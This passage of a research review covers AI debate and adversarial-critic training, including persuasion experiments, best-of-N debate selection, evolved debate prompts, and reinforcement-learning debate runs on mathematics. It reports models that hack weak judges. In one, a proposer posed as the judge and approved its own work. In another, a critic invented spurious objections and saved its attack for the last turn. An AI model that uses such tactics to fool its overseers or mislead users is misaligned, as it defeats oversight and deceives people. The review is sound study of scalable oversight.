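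|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Choosing replies raised the persuasive effect of an eight-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method helped models from the large AI companies much less, adding 0.63 points on average.

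The loss of accuracy seems to be a side effect of making more claims. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the models and prompts that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. Telling a model to make things up lowered its accuracy further but did not make it more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training made an estimated 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which models also persuaded voters by presenting facts and evidence.

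Arnesen and colleagues' debater also learned to supply more material, but software checked its quotations and the judge saw the other side's evidence. In the political conversations, a person heard only one speaker and had a few minutes to react. Supplying more material can therefore help a judge in a debate but mislead someone who hears only one side.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people, including elite debaters. The models had no special training in persuasion and were only told to argue using information. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

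| Human persuaders | AI's lead in opinion change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 4.1 points |

In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

Most of the advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This supports using word limits in debates with human judges. It also suggests that a person would struggle to debate an unrestricted AI, because it could make claims faster than the person could answer them.

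These experiments measured changes of opinion on policy questions, so they can't show whether people ended up with truer beliefs. They do show that models can be persuasive without debate training. The added risk from such training depends on how much more persuasive it makes the model and whether the model also learns to be accurate.

### When the trained model speaks alone

Supporters of debate can reply that persuasion training goes wrong because nobody challenges the persuader. If a debater invents a statistic, its opponent gains by exposing it, while a consultant that invents one loses nothing unless the judge notices.

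Arnesen and colleagues' results only partly support this argument, because their debaters' rebuttals made no measurable difference. An opponent can discourage a false claim only if it can recognise that the claim is false and convince the judge of this.

Even if an opponent deters false claims during training, there is no opponent when the model answers a user alone. Irving and colleagues' proposal allows for this, since a user would take the opening answer and skip the debate. That is harmless if training has made the model reliably honest, but the model may have learned to avoid false claims only when someone is there to challenge them. It would then have a trained debater's skills and no reason to avoid misleading an ordinary user.

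Assigning sides adds to the risk, because the model then spends half of its training defending wrong answers as convincingly as possible. Kirchner and colleagues' prover has a similar problem, because the helpful and sneaky provers are one model with two prompts, and anyone who can change the prompt can get solutions written to deceive. The researchers suggest a good use for these solutions, training critics to find subtle mistakes, but a developer would not want to release the same model to the public.

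Nobody has yet trained a model in debate and measured how often it misleads people who hear only its side. A developer could avoid this risk by keeping an opponent and a judge in place whenever people rely on the model's answers, but that would mean running a whole debate for every question.

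## Optimising debaters without changing their weights, 2025 and 2026

A training run is expensive, and a disappointing result is hard to interpret because either the debate format or poorly chosen settings for the learning algorithm may be at fault. Selecting outputs by best-of-N, as Khan and colleagues did in 2024, avoids much of this difficulty. It works even with commercial models whose weights outsiders can't change. It also lets researchers strengthen one player without changing the other, which is impossible in self-play because both players are the same model.

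In 2026 Arcadia Alignment used selection to test whether a proposer that wins more debates also gives more correct solutions. Its main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, with its reasoning mode switched off to save money. The judges were smaller open-weight models, mainly Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions came from three benchmarks:

- LiveCodeBench, which consists of competitive programming problems.
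- ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.
- miniF2F-LEAN, which asks for proofs of mathematical theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

The researchers picked questions that Sonnet got right in more than 5% but no more than 60% of its attempts, so that there was room for improvement. The judge saw the whole problem and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, without reasoning first. Its score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers instructed the critic to attack all solutions, even correct ones, and never concede. In the version with a rebuttal, the proposer had to defend its solution in the same way.

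### Selecting from the last speech backwards

For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest format, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 model calls per question and cost around $500, plus about $3 for judging. Another round, with 20 samples per rebuttal, would have added a million calls.

The critic wants the judge to reject the solution, and the proposer wants a solution that survives the critic. The selection therefore starts with the last speech and works back. Without a rebuttal, it has four steps:

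1. The judge scores every solution together with each of its critiques.
2. For each solution, the critic favours the critiques that lower the score most.
3. The solution's value is its average score under that choice of critiques.
4. The proposer favours the solutions with the highest values, and the researchers use the answer key to calculate how often its choice is correct.

When the debate includes a rebuttal, the proposer first favours the best reply to each critique, and the critic then chooses its critique based on those replies.

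"Favours" has an exact meaning here. Suppose someone draws *n* solutions at random from a pool of *N*, allowing repeats, and keeps the best one. If *r* is a solution's rank, with *N* for the best, the probability of keeping that solution is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

The first term is the probability that no draw beats the solution, and the second is the probability that every draw is worse. With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being chosen, and the top five together have a 65% chance. The researchers can vary *n* separately for the proposer and the critic without generating new text.

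An invented example shows why a critic can help without being optimised. The proposer writes one correct solution and one wrong one. Without a critic, the judge scores the correct solution 0.6 and the wrong one 0.8, so the wrong one is selected. The critic then writes two critiques of each solution. The judge's scores become 0.6 and 0.5 for the correct solution, and 0.7 and 0.1 for the wrong one.

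With an average critic, the correct solution scores 0.55 and the wrong one 0.40, so the proposer now picks the correct one. With a critic that always finds its most damaging critique, they score 0.5 and 0.1. The gap is wider, but the proposer makes the same choice, so optimising the critic has added nothing.

Other invented scores give other results:

| Correct solution's scores | Wrong solution's scores | Choice with an average critic | Choice with the strongest critic |
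|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.1 | Correct (0.55 against 0.40) | Correct (0.5 against 0.1) |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.4 | Wrong (0.55 against 0.60) | Correct (0.5 against 0.4) |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.4 | Correct (0.55 against 0.45) | Wrong (0.2 against 0.4) |

In the last row, one misleading critique of the correct solution fools the judge, and a stronger critic is more likely to use it.

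### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

| | LiveCodeBench | ARC-AGI-1 | miniF2F-LEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting solutions with the judge alone | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Signs of judge hacking |
| Adding a critic | Reduced judge hacking and raised accuracy | No judge hacking to reduce | Reduced judge hacking and raised accuracy |
| Adding a rebuttal | Raised accuracy | Raised accuracy | Lowered accuracy |
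| Optimising the critic | No measurable gain | No measurable gain | No measurable gain |

On LiveCodeBench, the proposer's win rate rose as its accuracy fell, a sign that it was hacking the judge. The ARC-AGI result shows that a weak judge can also provide useful feedback on its own, at least for a while. When Kenton and colleagues trained a single model on a judge's reward, it learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried, so stronger optimisation might have reversed the gain on ARC-AGI too.

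On Lean, the rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate more than on the other tasks but lowered its accuracy. This is likely because the judge couldn't run the proof. When a critic says a lemma doesn't exist and the proposer insists it does, the judge has to know Lean's library well enough to tell who is right. The instructions also required the proposer to defend proofs that didn't work. On the grid puzzles, by contrast, a debater can point to a particular cell, and the judge can compare it with the examples.

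A debate also gives the judge more text, which takes more computing to produce. The researchers therefore ran a comparison in which Sonnet could think before answering, up to the length of the longest debate transcript. This improved its solutions on all three tasks. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

The comparison matches the length of a single transcript, though. Each solution's value in the debate came from 50 critiques and, with rebuttals, 1,000 replies, so the proposer in the comparison had far less computing. The result shows that critiques carry information that a longer solution lacks, but it doesn't show that debate needs less computing to get correct answers.

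The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 randomly chosen questions, leaving out those that Sonnet always or never solved. They found similar patterns, though the gain from rebuttals on ARC-AGI was larger.

### Why optimising the critic made no measurable difference

A follow-up analysis in the comments on the report separated the effects of two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging them, which gives a steadier estimate of how well a solution stands up to criticism, had a large effect. Picking the most damaging one had very little effect, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

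Likewise, in the invented example, if the judge saw just one random critique of each solution, the wrong solution would still win half the time, whenever its critique left it at 0.7. The "unoptimised" critic in these experiments was already strong because its score averaged 50 attempts. A training run would usually have far fewer critiques of each solution, although some of the noise would average out over many updates.

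The effect of optimising the critic also varied between questions. It helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, because the better critiques gave an input on which the program failed. It lowered accuracy on another question, where even the best critique contained no such input. That critique presented a "concrete failing case", but its own working showed that the program had given the right answer.

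One transcript that Arcadia presents as a success is less reassuring than it seems. The program had to calculate how many moves a random walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. It used a guessed formula that happened to fit the sample in the problem. Two critiques tested the formula on a star with two arms of length one, where it gives 6. The weaker critique's own calculation also gave 6, but it called the match a coincidence, and the judge scored the program 0.59. The stronger critique's calculation gave 4, so it called the formula wrong, and the judge's score fell to 0.

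The correct number is 5. The first move takes the walker to one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. The formula fails on this input, so the judge was right to reject the program, but the critic's arithmetic was also wrong. A judge that answers in one word probably didn't check the arithmetic. The same confident mistake about a correct program might also have persuaded the judge, and selection would then favour such mistakes.

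Arcadia does not conclude that training the critic is useless. Its estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit, because stronger selection rests on fewer and fewer of the sampled critiques. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, the critic seemed to help slightly when selection of the proposer was also strong, but the confidence interval included zero. The researchers give further reasons why the result might change:

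- The questions may have been too easy. With a critic and a rebuttal, accuracy on two of the tasks was close to its maximum, which left little for a better critic to improve.
- The proposer may not have been under enough pressure. A fixed critic is good enough until the proposer learns to get past it, and in these experiments the proposer never clearly did.
- Without its reasoning mode, the critic often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust it.

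The judge's lack of reasoning mattered less. On LiveCodeBench, the researchers let the Qwen judge reason and sampled its verdict eight times. This raised the judge's accuracy when it worked alone but did not change their conclusions about the critic and the rebuttal.

### How far selection resembles training

Arcadia bases its comparison with reinforcement learning partly on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao et al. used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the smaller ones using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and later fell. When plotted against the smaller model's score, it followed similar curves for the two methods. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the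 two scores but reached a higher peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also found one law that fitted both best-of-N and a method that reweights a model's outputs according to their reward.

The 2022 paper also gives a way to see how gentle Arcadia's selection was. It measures how far selection moves a model's outputs from their original distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-N is

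KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This distance is about 1.4 for *n* = 10 and 2.0 for *n* = 20. Gao and colleagues went up to *n* = 60,000, where it is about 10. They warn against using this measure to compare best-of-N selection with reinforcement learning, which covers much more distance for the same improvement. Even for best-of-N, Arcadia explored only the early part of the curve. Its researchers argue that this was enough, since win rates moved by more than 20 points and judge hacking had already appeared in some settings. For predicting a training run, they trust the direction of each curve more than its final accuracy.

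That evidence comes from models optimised against a fixed reward, with no opponent. When a critic learns as well, the proposer's reward keeps changing, which Arcadia acknowledges makes the comparison less straightforward. Selection also leaves out anything that carries over from one question to the next. If training made a habit of a phrase that fools the judge, a critic that learned to expose the phrase would be useful far more often than it was here.

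### Evolving debate prompts

Selecting prompts, unlike selecting single answers, can carry a strategy from one question to the next. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolved instructions for debaters on the QuALITY reading questions. They began with 35 prompts, some as short as "You lie", in seven families such as rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they tested the prompts against each other in debates, removed the worse half of nearly every family, and had a language model write variations on the rest.

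The researchers selected prompts in two ways. When selecting for persuasion, they favoured prompts whose debater won. When selecting for truth, they scored two prompts together by whether the judge chose the correct answer, which required an answer key. They then measured how much less accurate the judge was on new questions than on those used for selection. The table shows how many percentage points smaller this drop was with persuasion prompts than with truth prompts, for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

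| Questions used for selection | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.9 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.9 | −3.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 3.2 |

Persuasion produced the smaller drop in ten of the twelve conditions. Reedi's earlier thesis on the same experiment, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, counts eight as statistically significant. But the largest differences come from sets of three to ten questions, and the test sets were equally small. A smaller drop also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, and Reedi and colleagues report only that persuasion prompts often matched or beat truth prompts on new questions. Besides their goals, the persuasion and truth setups differed in whether they selected single prompts or pairs, and in their instructions for writing the variations.

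In one condition, prompts that won more debates also made the judge more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation covers all seven families, including one that the researchers deliberately bred to argue badly, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is among competent debaters. In a run with the smallest model and 100 questions, the rationality prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

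## Reinforcement learning on mathematics with a critic that fooled the judge, 2026

Reinforcement learning can train a model to give misleading critiques routinely, which best-of-N sampling can't do because it leaves the model unchanged. Wells and colleagues (2026), in work that Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own, used self-play to train one model as both proposer and critic. The proposer's answers improved, but the critic learned to call every solution wrong, and the judge increasingly accepted its critiques.

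### Four ways to train the same model

The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model from Meta, and its weights stayed fixed. In another set of runs, the Qwen model itself was the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics. The researchers hid only the correct answer from the judge.

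They compared four kinds of training:

| Run | What the model writes | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | A solution | The judge's verdict |
| Short debate | A solution and a critique | The judge's verdict |
| Long debate | A solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a last word from the critic | The judge's verdict |
| True answers | A solution | Whether the answer is correct |

The judge-only run is a form of open consultancy. In the debates, the proposer gains when the judge accepts its solution, and the critic gains whatever the proposer loses. Each player reasons privately before its first turn. The model can write at most 768 tokens, or a few hundred words, each time it reasons or argues.

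At each training step, the model held eight debates on each of 64 questions. The algorithm compared each proposer's reward with the average for the eight proposers on the same question, and made the above-average attempts more likely. It did the same for the critics.

Wells and colleagues expected the true answers to give the best results and the judge alone to give the worst, with the debates in between.

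### Better answers, worse verdicts

With the Llama judge, the proposer became more accurate on new problems in all four runs, and both debate runs ended up between the two reference runs. With the Qwen judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart. Qwen could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began, so a critic had little to add.

The judge, however, became less accurate. In the long debate with the Llama judge, its accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. By the later stages, the proposer could expect to lose most of its debates with the Llama judge, yet its answers kept improving.

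In the transcripts, the critic won by repeating in strong, emotional language that the solution was incomplete or fell short of a full proof. This complaint can be true but irrelevant, because a MATH answer can be right without a full proof. In the long debate, the critic also learned to agree with the solution at first, which left the proposer nothing to rebut, and then to attack in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

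The gain over the judge-only run is tentative. The curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the judge-only prompts. They also didn't test an untrained critic, so it isn't clear that training the critic contributed anything. Cost was one obstacle to doing more runs, since a run of 100 steps cost about $250 and running four set-ups three times each would have cost about $3,000.

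The critic's behaviour is easier to believe, since it appeared with both judges and follows from the rules of the game.

### Why a false objection pays

A critic that gets a reward of 1 whenever the proposer loses benefits from any objection the judge accepts, even a false one. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions when the critic says they are correct. The critic's average reward on those solutions is 0.1. If it instead invents a fatal gap, and the judge accepts that objection 80% of the time, its average reward is 0.8.

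The same speech also works against wrong solutions, so the critic doesn't need to know whether a solution is correct. Finding a real error takes work, and most of the solutions in this experiment probably had none. The critic doesn't seem to have been honestly mistaken, since the same Qwen model, acting as a judge, could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly before training.

The proposer can keep improving while it loses, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic's new habit lowers the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 20%, and of wrong ones from 30% to 5%. An accepted solution earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If half of the proposer's solutions are correct, the averages are:

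| | Honest critic | Critic that always attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a correct solution | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Reward for a wrong solution | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average over all solutions | 0.60 | 0.125 |
| Correct solution's lead over the average | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 57.5% |

A correct solution now loses four times out of five, but it still scores above the average. The algorithm trains the proposer only on the difference between a solution's score and the average, so lowering all scores equally doesn't change what the proposer learns.

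But the proposer has less to learn from. With four correct and four wrong solutions to a question, the judge will reject all eight about a third of the time, and the proposer then learns nothing from that question because every attempt earned the same reward. If the critic became so convincing that the judge accepted correct and wrong solutions equally often, training would no longer favor correct solutions. If the attacks worked better on correct solutions than on wrong ones, training would make the answers worse.

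Judge accuracy is a poor guide to how close this danger is, because it also depends on how many of the proposer's solutions are correct. If 90% were correct in the example, the judge would be right only 27.5% of the time, because it would have more correct solutions to reject, even with the same acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions as before. To see whether the reward still favours correct solutions, a developer has to compare those two rates.

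### Does it matter if the critic lies?

In a post about their study, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Like Irving and colleagues, they would use only the proposer's first answer after training. They therefore accept a critic that lies, as long as its attacks lead to better first answers.

Wells and colleagues accept that a developer might reason this way, but they also say that the judge hacking may be their most important observation. The lawyer comparison assumes that the judge can still tell a good case from a bad one, so a dishonest critic is tolerable only while that holds. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, accuracy collapsed when the critic could write as much as it liked, so they capped the length of its arguments.

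The critic and the proposer also share weights, so debate training could still make the model more misleading outside a debate, even though nobody assigned it wrong answers to defend.

Wells and colleagues think the critic fooled the judge because the game gives it no reason to be honest and always lets it speak last. They suggest having both players write their final statements at the same time, or giving the critic a large penalty when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. They don't know whether such changes would make the game reliable or only reveal another way to fool the judge.

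The penalty requires someone to decide whether the critique was spurious. If the same judge decides, the penalty will be unreliable, because that judge has already failed to recognize spurious critiques. The proposer would also gain by calling every critique spurious, including the good ones.

### How much room the task left

Kenton and colleagues object that the experiment was too easy. Before any training, the Qwen model could solve most of the MATH problems and recognise most correct solutions. They think Wells and colleagues therefore limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, weakening the model to leave room for improvement. In a realistic case, the model would still have to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

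The 768-token limit matters most for interpreting the rise in proposer accuracy. A model that can solve a problem in 3,000 tokens but has only 768 may improve just by learning to be brief. Even a poor reward could teach it that, because a solution that breaks off before the answer looks bad to any judge. This would be consistent with accuracy rising in every run, including the one with a weak judge and no critic, but it would not explain why debate did better than the judge alone.

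An easy task may also have made the critic worse. When most solutions are correct, a critic that looks for real errors will usually find none, and then it can win only by inventing them. On harder problems, honest criticism would be rewarded more often, but dishonest criticism would still be rewarded too, as Kenton and colleagues' critic showed.

Wells and colleagues concede part of the objection. They say they have struggled to find tasks that are easy to score but still leave large open models room to improve, because developers have already trained these models heavily on many of the obvious tasks. The team has since started exploring other datasets.

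### Checking the critic's claim outside the debate

One way to keep a judge from believing false objections is to have something more reliable check them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a critic this way in *RLAC*, short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic. The critic names one specific error that the output probably contains, instead of arguing that the output is bad, and an external validator checks whether the error is there.

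When the task is to write a short biography, the critic picks out one claim that it thinks is false. The validator is FactScore, a tool that checks whether the claim appears in the biography and whether it agrees with Wikipedia. If the claim is there and is false, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. When the task is to write a program, the critic proposes a test that it expects the program to fail.

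The critic can't win by attributing something to the biography that isn't there, or by being emphatic, since the validator doesn't evaluate its rhetoric. With a perfect validator, a correct output earns 1 whatever the critic does. In the example above, a correct solution earned 0.20.

Wu and colleagues also wanted to save on checking. A biography of eight sentences may contain 30 separate claims, and a program can fail on any of an unlimited number of inputs. An output is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, which is the same as saying that it meets the one it is most likely to fail. They therefore write the goal of training as

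max over generators, min over critics, of the average of R(*s*, *a*, *c*),

where *s* is the instruction, *a* is the output and *c* is the requirement that the critic names. R is 1 if the output meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The generator tries to raise the average and the critic tries to lower it. This gives the same result as checking everything, but only if the critic always finds a failure when there is one. Against a weaker critic, a flawed output will often earn full reward.

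For each person in the training set, the generator wrote ten biographies and the critic challenged four claims in each. Both models then learned by DPO, the generator from biographies that had survived or failed a challenge and the critic from challenges that had succeeded or failed. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies of 50 new people, with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

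| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Reward model that scores the whole text | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than checking every claim and used less than a fifth as many checks. The reduction in checks matters more than the small lead in accuracy, especially as FactScore both supplied the training reward and measured the result. The gains on programming were smaller. A Qwen2.5-Coder model averaged 55.1 across several benchmarks before training, 55.9 after training on existing sets of tests, and 56.6 after training with RLAC. But RLAC ran only 192,000 tests during training, compared with about 7.9 million when training on the existing sets.

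To find out whether the validator was essential, Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones. The share of facts that a smaller model got right fell to 60.7%, just below the 61.9% it had achieved without training. In this test, an adversarial critic was therefore of no use by itself. This is a serious limitation for scalable oversight, because the hardest tasks have no Wikipedia or test suite to settle a dispute. A debate could still use part of this idea by requiring the critic to make an objection small enough to check. In mathematics, the critic could have to name one line of a calculation, which a computer could then verify, and it would get no reward for objecting only that "this is not a complete proof".

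The other question was whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment had found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic, while Wu and colleagues found that an untrained critic became less effective. On the programming task, the share of the untrained critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the generator learned to get around them. A trained critic stayed above 39%. The findings are compatible because Arcadia used best-of-N, which gave its proposer no chance to learn how to get around a fixed critic.

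However, training the critic had only a small effect on the final programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the generator solved 93.3% with a trained critic and 92.1% with an untrained one, a difference of about two problems.

The biography results are harder to interpret. With the untrained critic, 82.5% of the smaller model's facts were correct, compared with 81.7% with the trained critic. Wu and colleagues call the higher figure superficial, because the model achieved it partly by saying less. With the trained critic, each biography contained about five more facts, roughly four of them correct. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a reader minds the extra error.

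## Full reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, 2026

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported debate training in which the judge stayed reliable. When their model trained without an opponent, it learned to fool the judge and its answers got worse. Its answers reached a higher accuracy and stayed there when it trained with a critic, but the researchers had to keep the critic's arguments short.

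In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues explain why they care about AI judges. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether the code is easy to maintain, and people can't read attempts that run to millions of tokens. They therefore expect developers to use each generation of models to reward the next, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. They also worry that if a judge often mistakenly rewards a coding agent for changing the tests it should pass, the agent may learn more generally that the ends justify the means.

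### One model in two roles

The researchers trained all the weights of a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. This model played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, publicly available model whose weights stayed fixed. The problems came from a private collection and resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The researchers used half of the problems for training and the other half for testing.

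| Run | What the model writes | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | A solution | The judge's verdict |
| Debate | A solution and a critique | The judge's verdict |
| Debate with rebuttal | A solution, a critique and a reply from the proposer | The judge's verdict |
| True answers | A solution | Whether the final answer is correct |

Only the last run used the true answers as a reward. In the other runs, the researchers used those answers only for measurement. Each player reasons before it writes, and neither the judge nor the other player sees that reasoning.

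The task left more room for improvement than the one in Wells and colleagues' *Research update* (2026). Flash Lite, the judge, solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge became the weaker of the two only during training, much as an older model would when supervising a newer one.

### Votes, word limits and two kinds of practice

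The proposer's reward, *r*, is its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic receives the rest. With a single vote, every reward would be 0 or 1, so a solution that nearly convinced the judge would often get the same reward as one that came nowhere close.

A critic that exceeds its word limit also loses an amount proportional to the excess:

critic's reward = 1 − *r* − λ × (words over the limit),

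where λ stands for the size of the penalty per word. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Rebuttals had a limit too, but solutions did not. The private reasoning could be as long as the critic wanted, so the limit restricted what it could tell the judge and not how carefully it could look for mistakes.

The model learns both roles at the same time. For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random. The model writes one version of everything before that turn and several versions of the turn itself, and the debate continues from each of these to a verdict. If the procedure picks the critique, for example, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. The critiques' rewards can be compared fairly because they all respond to the same solution. The model learns only from the chosen turn, so in a debate without a rebuttal, about half of the training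 goes to solutions and half to critiques.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To detect judge hacking, the researchers sort the judge's verdicts into four groups. True positives (TP) are correct solutions that the judge accepts, and true negatives (TN) are wrong solutions that it rejects. False positives (FP) are wrong solutions that it accepts, and false negatives (FN) are correct solutions that it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four:

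MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It ranges from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right. These invented examples each have 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct:

| | Before hacking | Proposer fools the judge | Critic fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 14 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
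| Proposer's average reward | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Judge accuracy | 81% | 72% | 42% |
| MCC | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

In the second example, the proposer solves no more problems than before, but its reward rises because the judge now accepts nearly everything. Judge accuracy falls by only nine points, since most of the solutions are correct, but the MCC falls by more than half. The MCC also falls when the critic fools the judge, so it can reveal hacking by either player.

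The MCC can also fall for an innocent reason: as a model gets better at mathematics, it stops making obvious mistakes, and its remaining wrong solutions are harder to spot. Checking the proposer's accuracy therefore helps. If the MCC falls while the answers get worse, as happened when the model trained against the judge alone, better mathematics can't be the whole explanation.

### Two points higher, and much longer lasting

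With the judge alone, the proposer's accuracy rose quickly, peaked and then declined, while its reward kept rising. In debate, the reward rose less and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The proposer's accuracy climbed more slowly but levelled off about 40% of the way through training instead of falling.

| Training | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
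| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

If the true answers show how much a perfect reward could achieve, debate recovered about 45% of what the weak judge had cost:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45.

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting plateau more important than the two-point gain. The table compares the runs at their best points, which a developer can't find without an answer key. Training past that point does much less harm with debate than with the other method, so the difference in practice could be well over two points, depending on how long the developer kept training.

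The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because it comes from three judge-only runs and four debate runs, and the debate runs differed in their word limits or prompts. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure is even less certain, since it depends on a single run with true answers. It would be about 57% if that run had peaked one point lower, and about 37% if it had peaked one point higher.

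The plateau is also harder to interpret because the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep training with two players stable. Only about half of that training went to solutions. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay in judge hacking, and a judge-only run at the lower rate would show how much.

A further test suggests that the plateau is more than a slow start. In the run with a 100-word limit, the researchers matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Ordinary self-play can hide learning, because the win rate stays level if both players improve equally. In these matches, the proposer kept getting stronger for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first quarter. After that, neither improved consistently. The researchers also saw no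 clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had feared.

### How the unopposed proposer won

The proposer that trained against the judge alone learned to write in a very authoritative tone, to skip difficult steps and sometimes to declare that a problem was flawed. It also added comments in which it posed as the judge or an imaginary critic and approved its own work. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge checked the solutions less and less. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated the proposer's steps.

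In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives straight after letter 8 and is typed first after lunch. Under that assumption, any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

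But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive while she is typing in the afternoon. Including those cases brings the total to 704. The proposer's solution omitted them and included several paragraphs about how clear and convincing it was. The judge accepted it. A critic could have pointed out the assumption in one sentence.

### How the players behaved in debate

With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, which often convinced the judge. It also objected to ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

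One problem asked for the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower limit for part of the expression, assumed that the numbers could reach it, and gave an answer of about 15.86. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the numbers could not reach that limit, because the equation that would produce them has only one real solution there. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The correct answer is about 15.97, close enough to the proposer's that a judge who only checked whether the result looked reasonable would probably have missed the mistake.

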